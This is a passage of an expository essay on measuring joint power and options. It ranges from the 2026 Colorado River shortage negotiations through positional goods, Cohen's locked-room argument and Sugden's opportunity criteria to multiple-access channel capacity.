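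Who bears a cut depends heavily on the rule. If the three states shared it in proportion to their entitlements, which the Court considered one lawful option, California would bear 59% of it, Arizona 37% and Nevada 4%. Under the 1968 condition, California would lose nothing until the canal had lost all its water. Under the treaty with Mexico, Mexico's share falls in an extraordinary drought by the same percentage as consumption in the United States.

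The two basins disagree about which must give way. The Compact says that the Upper Basin states will not "cause the flow of the river at Lee Ferry", the dividing point between the basins, "to be depleted" below 75 million acre-feet over any ten years. Adding half of Mexico's water brings the figure to 82.5 million. The Arizona Daily Star's *CAP joins lawsuit against US over Colorado River cuts* reports that, according to the canal's general manager, Brenda Burman, the ten-year total fell below this level for the first time in the year ending September 2026. Upper Basin officials reply that the weather, not their states, depleted the river. The wording partly supports them, since a promise not to cause depletion is weaker than a promise to deliver, although the Compact's separate clause on Mexico's water says "deliver". If the Lower Basin is entitled to its 8.25 million a year whatever the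 weather, a river carrying 10.3 million would leave the Upper Basin about 2 million of its 7.5 million.

### The talks up to December 2026

The rules for sharing shortages expire at the end of 2026, and in February the seven states were still deadlocked after years of trying to agree on new ones. According to Colorado Politics' *No deal* (2026), the Lower Basin states had offered to give up 27% of Arizona's allocation, 17% of Nevada's and 10% of California's. Those percentages come to about 756,000, 51,000 and 440,000 acre-feet a year. Arizona would have borne 61% of the total cut and California 35%, which puts the offer between proportional cuts and strict priority. The Upper Basin states did not firmly commit to cuts, arguing that they already use less when less snow melts.

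On 21 August the Interior Department imposed its own ten-year plan, which allows cuts to the Lower Basin of up to 3.6 million acre-feet a year and requires none from the Upper Basin. For 2027 and 2028, Arizona loses 760,000 acre-feet a year and Nevada loses 210,000, about 70% of Nevada's entitlement (Duhownik, *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts*). Nevada sued on 24 August, Arizona joined in October, and the canal's operator asked to join soon afterwards. They want the government to redo the plan, taking account of the harm and spreading the cuts more evenly, according to KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026). In early November the government asked for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

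Meanwhile, the three Lower Basin states have been negotiating how to share the cuts among themselves. California has to cut its use by 440,000 acre-feet, as in the February offer. Its Metropolitan Water District, which serves 19 million people around Los Angeles and San Diego, originally planned to provide half of that water and leave the rest to farm districts. KUNC's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026) reports that the farm agencies have not accepted Metropolitan's offer of payment, and that Metropolitan may have to provide nearly all of the water.

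The most important of those farm districts is the Imperial Irrigation District, which uses more Colorado River water than anyone else in the West and has strong legal protection for it. In late November the states sent the federal government a draft that still includes California's full amount. Imperial is not part of the agreement, according to KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026), published on 2 December. Its water manager had said in November that the district had not made a definitive decision, and its board has continued a separate programme that could save about 160,000 acre-feet in 2026. Metropolitan's board had not yet approved the larger cut, and Arizona's legislature must also approve the agreement. The states want it to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Arizona's chief negotiator, Tom Buschatzke, said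 they might settle the remaining details after that date if all parties had agreed in principle.

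## Positional goods

A positional good is one whose worth to its holder depends on rank or on how few others have it. Such goods stay scarce however much a society produces. Runners can all get faster, but a race still has only one winner. By contrast, a run of wet years would ease the dispute over the Colorado River, because more of the competing claims would fit within its flow.

### Hirsch's account

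The term "positional goods" comes from Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Hirsch asked why people in rich countries kept pursuing economic growth when it seemed to bring them so little satisfaction. He divided the economy into material and positional parts. In the material economy, better methods let each worker produce more, so things that only a few can afford today reach most people later. The positional economy covers goods, jobs and social positions that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or that crowding spoils. Once people have enough food, clothing and shelter, they turn to things like suburban homes, land for leisure and top jobs, which growth cannot supply to everybody.

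Any one person can get a house in the best street by earning more than the others who want one, but if everyone's income doubles, the same people get the houses and pay more for them. Reisman (1990) calls this an "adding-up problem" in *Social Limits and Collective Action*.

Hirsch gave no formal definition, and later writers have used the term in different ways. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply can hardly grow, at least without a loss of quality. These include Old Master paintings and access to the seashore, which people can enjoy without comparing themselves with anyone. Adding up people's options overcounts these goods in the same way as the village plot. Status is different because it gives less satisfaction as more people have it, and a badge of distinction no longer distinguishes anyone once everybody wears it.

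When more people want a positional good than can have it, Hirsch expected one of three results. If nothing restricts access, the good becomes crowded, as when a suburb fills up and newer suburbs cut it off from the countryside. If owners can sell to the highest bidder, only the richest get it, as with leisure land. If employers choose among candidates for leading jobs, they demand more qualifications, so candidates study longer for jobs that earlier candidates got with less study. The usual image of this waste is everyone standing on tiptoe, as in the title of Shaharit's essay on Hirsch's book, *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016).

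Hirsch also thought that such competition would take more of people's effort as they grew richer. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, disputes this. People with plenty of goods may care more about extra status, since status cannot rise on average, but the paper finds that price changes as consumption grows can outweigh this effect. Competition for rank therefore need not intensify with wealth, though the number of top places is limited at any income.

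### Ten people and ten ranks

Suppose ten people compete for ten places, from first to tenth, with no ties. Each person can reach any place, depending on how well the others do, so each has log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, of reachable options. The sum is 33.2 bits.

In a feasible profile, no two people have the same place. Any of the ten can come first, any of the remaining nine can come second, and so on, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 profiles. Joint power is therefore 21.8 bits, and the overcount is 11.4 bits. The sum includes infeasible combinations, such as all ten people coming first.

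For n people, the sum is n log₂ n and joint power is log₂ n!. Stirling's formula gives a close approximation to the factorial:

ln n! ≈ n ln n − n + ½ ln(2πn)

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. Subtracting the result from n log₂ n cancels the largest term and leaves

overcount ≈ n log₂ e − ½ log₂(2πn)

The overcount per person is this figure divided by n. After the division, the second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the overcount per person approaches log₂ e, or about 1.44 bits.

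| People | Sum of reachable bits | Joint power | Overcount | Overcount per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 33.2 | 21.8 | 11.4 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 664.4 | 524.8 | 139.6 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 9,965.8 | 8,529.4 | 1,436.4 | 1.44 |

The number e comes from the rate at which the share of combinations that can occur shrinks as people are added. With n people, that share is n!/nⁿ. Adding one more person divides it by (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches e, about 2.72, as n grows.

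The overcount is a smaller share of the sum for ranks than for a single prize. With 100 people, it is 21% of the sum for ranks and 93% for the prize, because all 100 places are filled but at most one person can have the prize. If people care only about who comes first, ranks become much more like the prize. With ten people, each then has two possible outcomes, so the sum is 10 bits, but only ten profiles are feasible, so joint power is 3.32 bits.

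Adding a competitor also raises everyone else's count. When an eleventh person joins, each of the original ten gains about 0.14 bits, although the only new outcome for them is eleventh place.

### Goods with a positional side

Most philosophers now use the definition from Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's 2006 paper on equality and positional goods. As Tyssedal quotes it, a positional good's value to its possessor depends on the possessor's "place in the distribution of the good". Brighouse and Swift's main examples are education, legal representation and political influence. A degree helps more in a job search when fewer rivals have one, but the knowledge it brings is worth having no matter how many people share it.

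*Positional Goods and Social Equality* (Cass, 2023) distinguishes goods like education from goods that are purely a matter of rank. First place in a race is "position-defined", because coming first means ranking above everyone else. Education is "position-sensitive", because its value in a job search depends on rank only as long as employers hire in a certain way. Brighouse and Swift pointed out that a society could weaken this link by paying all jobs equally or allocating them by lottery. Cass also mentions rules that would stop employers from rewarding qualifications a job does not need. No such rule could weaken the link between first place and rank, because a gold medal awarded by lottery would be a different good.

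Brighouse and Swift concluded from their definition that if the worth of a person's education falls as others get more of it, then reducing the education of the best-educated should benefit everyone else in some respect. Even people who care only about the worst-off, and not about equality itself, would then have a reason to favour the reduction. Christopher Freiman, in *Priority and Position* (2014), calls this argument the strongest available case for egalitarianism, but questions it.

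Tyssedal illustrates the problem with ten people competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the three best educated. If a reform narrows the gaps in education without changing the order, the same three people get the jobs. If it gives everyone the same education, employers must choose some other way, and seven people still go without. Hirsch had made the same point about expanding education, which does not create more attractive jobs either. This argument is convincing where employers hire strictly by rank, but weaker where the size of the gap matters. In a lawsuit, for example, one side's chances may improve if the other side can spend less on lawyers.

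### A degree for everyone

Expanding education leads to a second error, which counting feasible profiles does not catch. Suppose ten people all left school with the same qualifications, and employers always fill three good jobs by drawing lots among them. Then a college opens with room for everyone. Employers now hire graduates first and draw lots only between equally qualified candidates. The effect on the count depends on what the modeller treats as a person's outcome:

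| A person's outcome | Sum before | Sum after | Joint power before | Joint power after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a degree or not | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Has a good job or not | 10 | 10 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Both of these | 10 | 20 | 6.91 | 13.98 |

If the outcome is the degree, each person can take one or not, whatever the others do. All 1,024 combinations can occur, so the sum and joint power both rise by 10 bits and the overcount is zero. If the outcome is the job, there are 120 ways to choose who gets the three jobs both before and after the college opens, and none of these measures changes.

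If everyone takes the degree, each person has a 3 in 10 chance of a good job, as they did before the college opened. Anyone who skips the degree now has no chance. People need years of study to get the chance they used to have without it, yet the count by degrees shows a large gain, with no overcount to reveal the problem.

Including both outcomes in the description does not solve this. The number of feasible profiles rises from 120 to 16,200, so joint power roughly doubles even though there are still three good jobs. Having a degree but no good job counts as one more option, just as arriving late does on the crowded road.

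A race raises the same difficulty. Suppose ten runners can each finish in any of 100 recorded times, whatever the others do. For times, the sum and joint power are both 66.4 bits. For places, with ties broken by lot, the sum is 33.2 bits and joint power is 21.8 bits. If training adds 100 faster times to each runner's range, both totals for times rise by 10 bits, but those for places stay the same. Cass notes that a runner may care about either times or places, and the definition of joint power does not determine which to count.

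In Heitzig and Potham's metric, the same choice arises in writing the list of possible goals. If the list includes "have a degree", the college raises a person's goal-attainment capability for it from 0 to nearly 1. If everyone wants a good job, a person's capability for "have a good job" is 0.3 beforehand and slightly less afterwards, because the metric discounts the years of study. Measured power therefore rises if the list includes both goals, but falls slightly if it includes only the job.

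To judge whether the college has given people more power, the modeller has to know whether they want degrees for the learning or for an advantage over other candidates. One test is whether the good would be worth as much to its holder if everyone else had it too. A degree would usually keep only part of its value.

The college may also do more than change who gets the existing good jobs. Hirsch's son Donald, in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, argues that education is not purely positional, because wider education can raise general prosperity if the whole economy depends on skilled workers. But he adds that its positional side may still grow, because pay depends increasingly on skill and employers filter candidates by qualifications even when these reveal little about suitability. How much of the extra power is real therefore depends partly on whether the graduates' skills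 lead to more good jobs, and counting the college's places cannot show this.

### Creating new ladders

One objection is that the number of top places is not fixed, because people can create new status hierarchies. Cass describes Freiman's version of this argument, which is based on what the philosopher John Rawls called "non-comparing groups". People compare themselves mainly with others in their own club, team or social class, and tend to value most the things they do well. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that everyone might see themselves as near the top by giving weight to different things. Economic growth helps pay for new hierarchies, such as those in the Paralympics and competitive video gaming.

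The objection is partly right. If ten people compete on two separate ladders instead of one, joint power doubles to 43.6 bits, and two different people can come first at something. With ten ladders, everyone could come first at something. But the sum of individual powers also doubles with two ladders, so it still overstates joint power by the same proportion, and the overcount rises from 11.4 to 22.9 bits.

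Bits are also a poor guide to whether new ladders help. Suppose that instead of adding a second ladder, the ten people split into two groups of five that never compare themselves with each other. Two people can now be first at once, yet the sum falls from 33.2 to 23.2 bits and joint power falls from 21.8 to 13.8 bits, because each person can reach only five places instead of ten.

Cass doubts that new ladders can replace the old ones. In existing societies, people tend to give economic standing much weight, whatever else they are good at. Success within a group also does not determine how outsiders treat its members, so a Paralympic champion may have every reason for self-respect and still face stigma elsewhere. If people rank the ladders against one another, they are again competing for places on a single ladder. Cass leaves it to sociologists to find out how far groups avoid comparing themselves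 with one another.

Another way to create more top places is to allow ties. Ten people can then finish in 102,247,563 different orders, and joint power rises from 21.8 to 26.6 bits. In one of these orders, everyone shares first place. Cass argues that sharing a gold medal with everyone would destroy most of its worth, since competitors want to be the single best. But Cass also treats a person's status as a citizen as a kind of rank, one where justice requires an equal place for everyone. In both cases, the order in which everyone ties adds one profile to the count.

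## Options that each person has but not everyone can use

Each of ten runners can win a race, and each of ten people around a table can take the single prize on it. Adding these options together is a mistake only if the total is treated as something the ten people have between them. Some philosophers and economists have argued that each person really has such an option, even though the group cannot use them all. If so, counting the prize ten times may not be a mistake.

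### Cohen's locked room

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen took up this problem in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). He wanted to know whether capitalism forces workers to sell their labour, given that some of them manage to set up businesses of their own. To show how a group can be less free than its members, he imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them could pick up the key and open the door, but the door would let out only one person and then lock for good. As it happens, nobody tries to leave. His argument runs as follows:

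1. A person is free to leave if they would succeed in leaving if they tried.
2. None of the other nine is going to try, or to interfere with somebody who does.
3. So any person we pick would succeed, and is free to leave.
4. We could have picked anyone, so each of the ten is free to leave.
5. Whatever happens, at least nine people will stay in the room.
6. So the ten are not free to leave as a group, although each of them is free to leave.

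Steps 4 and 6 are compatible because each person's freedom depends on the others staying where they are. "Ann would get out if she tried" and "Bob would get out if he tried" are both true, but they describe different situations, and there is no situation in which both get out. Cohen called a group collectively unfree to do something when its members cannot all do it. The group is more unfree when a smaller share of its members could do it.

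The room example has the same structure as the prize example, so the sum of 10 bits corresponds to step 4 and the joint power of 3.46 bits corresponds to step 5.

Cohen thought that British workers were in a similar position. Immigrants who had arrived with little were running their own shops, so there were ways out of the working class. Each worker was free to leave because there were more ways out than workers trying to use them. But there were far too few for all the workers to leave, so they were collectively unfree.

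### Objections to the argument

Critics have attacked both halves of the argument. George Brenkert challenged the claim that each worker is free to leave because there are more ways out than workers trying to take them. In *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, Cohen (1985) restated and defended the claim.

John Gray, a political philosopher who thinks capitalist institutions are the best at promoting freedom, objected from the other political side. In *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* (Cambridge University Press, online 2009), he calls Cohen's argument formidable but flawed at several crucial points. He first objects that Cohen makes at least three arguments, which need to be assessed separately.

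Frank Hindriks has objected that only groups able to make decisions, such as companies, can be free or unfree. The ten people in the room are just a collection of individuals. But Cohen's definition does not require the group to decide anything, only that its members cannot all leave. Joint power does not require a group decision either.

A harder objection is that collective unfreedom is very common and usually harmless. Cohen considered a hotel that offers its 100 guests a coach trip with 40 seats, when only 30 of them want to go. By his definition the guests are collectively unfree to take the trip, which seems odd when everyone who wants a seat gets one. Cohen replied that if all 100 wanted to go, we would say that they were not all free to go, and that a lack of interest does not create a freedom. Similarly, a ban on leaving the country restricts people who have no plans to travel. The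 reply is convincing as an account of what freedom is, but in making it Cohen concedes that the missing 60 seats do no harm, which is the main reason someone might count the trip in full for every guest.

### Trying and wanting

In *Functionings and Capabilities* (2002), the economists Kaushik Basu and Luis Felipe López-Calva imagine a party with 100 guests and ten chairs. Most guests prefer to stand and talk, and one chair stays empty all evening. The paper also describes a train compartment with ten seats, for which the railway has sold 100 tickets. One seat stays empty there too, because the passengers are too polite to take it, although many would like to. Basu and López-Calva say that everyone at the party is free to sit, but that it would be wrong to say this of everyone on the train.

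The party and the train differ only in how many people want to sit, so any measure that counts options gives the same result for both. In each case, all 100 people can individually sit or stand, which adds up to 100 bits, but at most ten can sit at once, so their joint power is 44.1 bits.

Cohen's reasoning would also give the same result in both cases. He said it matters to his argument that nobody tries to leave the room, but he did not say why. If a passenger took the last seat, the others would politely let them, so the first step of his argument implies that each passenger is free to sit. On this point Basu and López-Calva have the better case, at least if the aim is to judge how well off the passengers are. The test should compare the number of seats with the number of people who want one, not the number who try to get one. The difference could be large for Cohen's workers. If many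 have given up on starting a business because they think it is hopeless, there may be more ways out than workers trying to use them, but fewer than workers who want to leave.

### How often people want the same thing

The strongest practical argument for counting an option in full is that people rarely want it at the same time. Suppose ten people each want the prize with the same probability, independently of one another, and a fair draw decides among those who do.

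| Chance that each person wants it | Two or more want it | Somebody who wants it has a rival | Somebody who wants it gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.6% | 16.6% | 91.5% |
| 0.05 | 8.6% | 37.0% | 80.3% |
| 0.1 | 26.4% | 61.3% | 65.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 99.8% | 20.0% |

The second column is 100% minus both the chance that nobody wants the prize and the chance that exactly one person does. At a probability of 0.02, these chances are 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, and 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or 16.7%, which leaves 1.6%. At 0.5, they are 1/1,024 and 10/1,024.

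When wants are rare, each person's option is nearly as good as a prize of their own. But the 1.6% figure makes the option look better than it is, because it includes cases in which nobody wants the prize. Someone who does want it will have at least one rival about one time in six. The last column better shows what the option is worth to its holder, and even there the loss at 0.02 is only 8.5%.

The size of the group matters as much as how likely each person is to want the option. If 100 people share the prize and each still wants it with probability 0.02, two or more want it 59.7% of the time. Having several units to share helps only up to a point. With ten chairs for 100 guests, there are too few chairs 1.1% of the time if each guest wants to sit with probability 0.05, 41.7% of the time at 0.1, and 99.4% of the time at 0.2.

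These figures also assume that people's wants are independent. Suppose instead that the prize is the only boat on an island, and that all ten people want it when there is a flood, which happens with probability 0.02, and never otherwise. Two or more people then want the boat 2% of the time, close to the 1.6% for independent wants. But because all ten want it at once, somebody who wants it gets it one time in ten instead of nine times in ten. For many safeguards, including lifeboats and hospital beds in an epidemic, the claim that not everyone will want the same thing at once is false exactly when people need the option.

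### The case for counting in full

Some of an option's value may not depend on anybody using it. The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach evaluates people's lives by what they can do and be as well as by what they achieve. In an example from Basu and López-Calva, somebody stays in Poland instead of going to Florida. To judge how well off that person is, we also need to know whether they could have gone or were, say, refused a US visa.

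James Foster and Sen suggested treating the ability to choose as an achievement in its own right, so that staying in Poland by choice is a different achievement from staying because there is no alternative. This gives the best argument for counting the prize ten times. Although the ten people cannot all have the prize, if nobody takes it, all ten go without it by choice and have that achievement at the same time. The count of ten then describes ten people who could each have had the prize and declined it.

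There is even a theorem in favour of simple counting. Suzumura and Xu (whose 1999 result Basu and López-Calva present) start from a person who cares about the menu as well as about the item they choose from it. They assume three things:

- If the person is indifferent between choosing an item from two different menus, adding the same new item to both does not change this, and likewise if they prefer one of the menus.
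- When a menu has two items, it does not matter which item the person turned down.
- For any item, choosing it from the full menu is better than choosing it from at least one smaller menu.

It follows that if a person would choose the same item from two menus, one menu is better than the other exactly when it has more items. Basu and López-Calva doubt the second assumption. Turning down something awful seems to show less freedom than turning down something almost as good as the item chosen, and nobody would freely turn down an item they liked better than the one they took.

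The theorem concerns one person's menu. Even if we accept all three assumptions, it gives a reason to count the prize as an option for Ann and a separate reason to count it as one for Bob, but no reason to add the two counts. The argument from the ability to choose is similarly limited, because all ten people have the option only until one of them takes the prize. The other nine then go without it, but no longer by choice, so a total that includes all ten options is right only while nobody has taken the prize.

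### The case against

As a group, the ten people in Cohen's room can settle only who leaves, if anyone does. Giving their total as 10 bits makes it sound as though they can together settle ten independent yes-or-no questions. Some philosophers have doubted that such a total can show progress at all, and Hillel Steiner even claimed that a society's total liberty cannot change.

Basu's version of the objection applies to ordinary markets. Textbook economics describes a shopper's opportunities as everything they could afford at current prices. Basu and López-Calva call the belief that every affordable purchase is available "in a sense, illusory", because what one person can buy depends on what others buy.

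Suppose Ann has ten apples, Bob has ten pears, and they can swap apples for pears one for one. Each can end up with any mixture of ten pieces of fruit, which makes 11 options, or 3.46 bits. But Bob gets whatever Ann doesn't, so if she ends up with eight apples and two pears, he has two apples and eight pears. Only 11 of the 121 combinations are possible, so their separate options add up to 6.92 bits while their joint power is 3.46 bits.

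Basu and López-Calva add that this makes the measure easy to inflate. In their example, a planner adds to one person's menu bundles that they like less than the one they already choose. Suppose Bob scores a bundle by multiplying its apples by its pears. His favourite of the 11 bundles is then five of each, which scores 25. A planner also offers him every bundle of up to ten apples and ten pears that scores below 25. His menu grows from 11 bundles to 74, or from 3.46 bits to 6.21, but he still takes five of each and nothing changes for anyone. Joint power stays at 3.46 bits as long as all the fruit must go to somebody, because Bob must still get whatever Ann leaves.

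They do not conclude that people in markets have no freedom. They think how much freedom each person has is open to dispute, and that the usual practice of equating that freedom with everything the person can afford may be too simple. They also note that the problem does not arise in game theory, where each player has a fixed list of strategies whatever the others choose. That is true of strategies, but whether Ann gets the prize she reaches for still depends on what Bob does.

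Because options are so hard to add up, Basu and López-Calva suggest that for now economists may have to judge societies by what people achieve, as the United Nations' Human Development Index does. One advantage is that people's achievements all occurred together. But judging by achievements alone doesn't distinguish the person who chose to stay in Poland from the one who had no visa.

### Sugden's criteria

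Robert Sugden keeps opportunity as the standard but judges the group's opportunities as a whole. In *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (2016), he rejects valuing each person's set of opportunities separately and then combining the values. An institution that only passes goods from one person to another cannot guarantee that each person will get what they pick regardless of what others pick. He adds that people in real markets can usually buy anything they can afford, but only if other people's choices stay the same, and only because of practical facts such as the stocks that firms hold.

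In Sugden's model, people start out owning goods and money, and each person receives a list of trades to choose from. His Opportunity Criterion has two conditions. First, the trades people choose must fit together, so that everything somebody buys is something that somebody else sells. Second, for every combination of trades that is possible but not on offer, at least one person must already have a trade on their list that would bring them the same goods and more money. Otherwise, the group lacks an opportunity that all its members might conceivably want to take together. A rule that forbids all trade meets the first condition but fails the second. If Ann could sell Bob a lamp for £10, for example, the rule prevents a trade that both might want, and neither has a better one on their list.

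The Strong Opportunity Criterion applies the same test to every smaller group, using only what its members own. For a group of one, this means the person must be free to keep what they have. Sugden proves that if everyone can trade at the same prices and those prices make supply match demand, the result always passes the strong test.

He also shows that unequal prices can pass the test when there are very few people. Suppose Ann can buy apples at £4 and sell them at £6, while Bob has to buy at £6 and sell at £4. With only the two of them, this passes. But if another Ann and another Bob join on the same terms, the two Bobs would both do better by trading with each other at £5. The rules do not allow it, so the test fails. As the economy grows by adding more copies of each person, only arrangements in which everyone trades at almost the same prices keep passing.

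None of this requires people to have consistent preferences, and the criteria avoid the ten-fold count because they consider only combinations that can occur. But they address a narrower question than the sum does. They do not assess distribution, as Sugden says of the basic version, so an economy in which Ann owns nearly everything can meet them. They also assume that every good already has an owner and can be divided into portions of any size. The prize on the table has no owner, and if the group gave it to Ann and let the others make her offers, the criteria could not be used to judge whether that was fairer than giving it to Bob.

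The criteria also do not measure how much opportunity an arrangement provides. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* (2021), Sugden showed how to extend the strong criterion to allow such comparisons. Crettez's *On Sugden’s normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets* (2022) addresses reforms that give some people new options but take others away. Crettez reports that, for Sugden, more opportunity is always welcome to an individual, but the same is not true for the group, where the test is whether people can take up their opportunities together. Crettez would allow a reform if everyone can still make the choice they made before and the new arrangement meets the strong criterion.

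Suppose a country opens its borders and the price of apples falls from £5 to £4. Ann used to sell two apples and Bob used to buy two, so the change costs Ann £2 and saves Bob £2. If the government moves £2 from Bob to Ann, both can end up with the same apples and money as before. The transfers balance because Ann sold as many apples as Bob bought. Ann still loses some options, since she could once sell five apples for £25 and would now get only £22, including the transfer. The reform is allowed even though it does not give everyone more options.

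## Joint control when people's actions interfere

Counting feasible profiles works when each combination of actions has a definite result. But suppose Ann and Bob share an office, each with a heater, and the weather also affects the temperature. The same two settings can then leave the room warm one day and cool the next. We need the noisy form of joint power to measure their control over the room, which is the information that all the actions together carry about the result.

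Let X₁ be Ann's action, X₂ Bob's action, and Y the result they share. I(X₁;Y) is the average number of bits that someone who sees only the result learns about Ann's action, with Bob's action treated as noise. I(X₁;Y|X₂) is the average number they learn if they already know Bob's action, so that it is treated as fixed. The "noise sum" is I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y), and the "fixed sum" is I(X₁;Y|X₂) + I(X₂;Y|X₁). Joint power, I(X₁,X₂;Y), is the average number of bits that someone who sees only the result learns about both actions together.

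### Several senders and one receiver

Radio engineers face the same problem when two phones transmit to one mast at the same time. Information theorists call a channel with several senders and one receiver a multiple-access channel. In *Lecture Notes on Network Information Theory* (El Gamal and Kim, 2010), the senders have independent messages. Each turns its message into a long series of signals, and the receiver tries to work out both messages from the mixture. A sender's rate is the number of bits it gets across per signal. The capacity region is the set of all pairs of rates that the senders can achieve while making the risk of error as small as they like by using a long enough series.

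Information theorists have solved this problem. If the senders choose their signals independently, their rates R₁ and R₂ must satisfy

R₁ ≤ I(X₁;Y|X₂)

R₂ ≤ I(X₂;Y|X₁)

R₁ + R₂ ≤ I(X₁,X₂;Y)

The senders can also alternate between different ways of choosing signals, which lets them achieve the rate pairs in between. Measuring people separately and adding the results leaves out the limit on R₁ + R₂.

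Suppose Ann and Bob each control one of two identical bulbs behind frosted glass, so an observer sees only whether the lamp is dark, dim or bright. This is the adder channel, in which Y = X₁ + X₂ and each X is 0 or 1. If each independently switches their bulb on half the time, the lamp is dim half the time, dark a quarter of the time and bright a quarter of the time. The result then has 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Knowing both actions removes all of it, so joint power is 1.5 bits.

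Someone who knows only Ann's action still faces two equally likely results, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Her action therefore accounts for 0.5 bits, and so does Bob's, which makes the noise sum 1.0. Someone who knows Bob's action can work out Ann's from the lamp, which gives 1 bit. The same holds with Ann and Bob swapped, so the fixed sum is 2.0.

The region contains the ways Ann and Bob can share the 1.5 bits. They cannot both send 1 bit per signal, but Ann can send 1 while Bob sends 0.5. The receiver works out Bob's message first, treating Ann's signals as noise, then subtracts his bulb from what it saw and reads Ann's signals exactly. El Gamal and Kim call this successive cancellation. If Ann and Bob swap roles half the time, each sends 0.75 bits per signal on average.

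### Why one sum is too low and the other too high

For any independent actions with a common result,

I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) ≤ I(X₁,X₂;Y) ≤ I(X₁;Y|X₂) + I(X₂;Y|X₁)

The proof starts from the chain rule, which says that we can learn about two actions one at a time:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁)

Because the actions are independent, Ann's action alone gives no information about Bob's. So I(X₂;Y|X₁) equals the information that the result and Ann's action together give about Bob's action. This is at least as much as the result gives alone, so I(X₂;Y|X₁) ≥ I(X₂;Y), and substituting the smaller quantity into the chain rule gives the left-hand inequality. By the same reasoning, I(X₁;Y|X₂) ≥ I(X₁;Y), and substituting the larger quantity gives the right-hand inequality. The same proof works for more people, taking them one at a time.

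With two people, the errors are equal, so joint power lies exactly halfway between the sums. Each error equals the information that one person's action gives about the other's once we know the result. For example, if the lamp is dim and Ann's bulb is on, Bob's must be off. With three or more people, the errors usually differ.

The inequality resembles the bounds on counted options, but it requires the same assumptions about people's behaviour throughout. Empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, is the maximum over all the ways a person might choose their actions, and the definition doesn't require Ann's figure to be consistent with Bob's. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end. If we assume that Bob flips his switch one time in ten, Ann's empowerment over the lamp is 0.53 bits. If we then assume that Ann flips hers one time in ten, Bob also has 0.53. The total is 1.06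 bits, although together they control only 1. As the assumed chance of flipping falls towards zero, the total rises to 2, the count we get by assuming that the other person does nothing. Treating others as noise guarantees an undercount only if we assume the same behaviour for Bob when measuring Ann as when measuring Bob himself.

### A shared office

In the office, suppose each person's heater changes the temperature by an amount that varies from day to day along a bell curve with a variance of 15, or a standard deviation of about 3.9 degrees. The weather adds its own variation with a variance of 1. Engineers would call this a Gaussian channel with a signal power of 15 and unit noise. The information that a Gaussian signal gets across is

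½ log₂(1 + signal/noise)

If we know what Bob did, the only noise in Ann's signal of 15 is the weather, which gives her ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits. Bob's figure is the same, so the fixed sum is 4 bits. If we count Bob's signal as noise, the total noise is 16, which gives Ann 0.48 bits and makes the noise sum 0.95. Their combined signal is 30, so joint power is ½ log₂ 31, or 2.48 bits.

*Information Spectrum Methods for MUltiple-Access Channels--Part III* (2026) covers the Gaussian channel with any number of senders, and credits its capacity region to Thomas Cover and Aaron Wyner. Every group of senders has its own limit, so ten people have 1,023 limits. With the office's figures, k people together can send at most ½ log₂(1 + 15k) bits.

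| People in the office | Noise sum | Joint power | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 2.48 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 3.62 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 5.28 | 200 |

The fixed sum repeats the mistake of counting one prize ten times, since it treats each person as having full control of a temperature they all share. The noise sum falls as people join, so it gives ten people less control over the room than one person alone, even though together they can change the temperature much more.

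### Acting independently and acting together

The definition of joint power so far assumes that Ann and Bob choose their actions independently. Capdepuy and colleagues, who applied the multiple-access channel to agents sharing an environment, distinguish total capacity from joint capacity. Total capacity is the most information that independent actions can carry about the result. Joint capacity is the most they can carry if the agents may coordinate, and it is never smaller than total capacity.

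For the two-bulb lamp, total capacity is 1.5 bits. Ann and Bob can exceed this by making dark, dim and bright equally likely, which requires their choices to match two-thirds of the time instead of half. Joint capacity is then log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The earlier counts of feasible profiles correspond to joint capacity, because log₂ of the number of profiles gives the capacity if the group can make them all equally likely.

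With the two-bulb lamp, matching in this way gives Ann's action about 0.082 bits of information about Bob's, yet capacity rises by 0.085 bits. This surprised Capdepuy and colleagues, who had expected the gain never to exceed the amount of coordination, as was true of most of the channels they sampled. They suggest that the shared information may somehow count twice, but they leave the question open.

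Coordination can matter much more than this. Suppose Ann and Bob each vote yes or no, and a coin toss decides the result when they disagree. If they vote independently, with yes and no equally likely, their joint power is 0.5 bits. If they agree to vote the same way, they determine the result completely, and their joint power is 1 bit.

| | Noise sum | Joint power, acting independently | Fixed sum | Joint power, coordinated |
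|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bulb lamp | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| Staircase lamp | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Vote with a coin toss | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Shared office | 0.95 | 2.48 | 4.00 | 2.97 |

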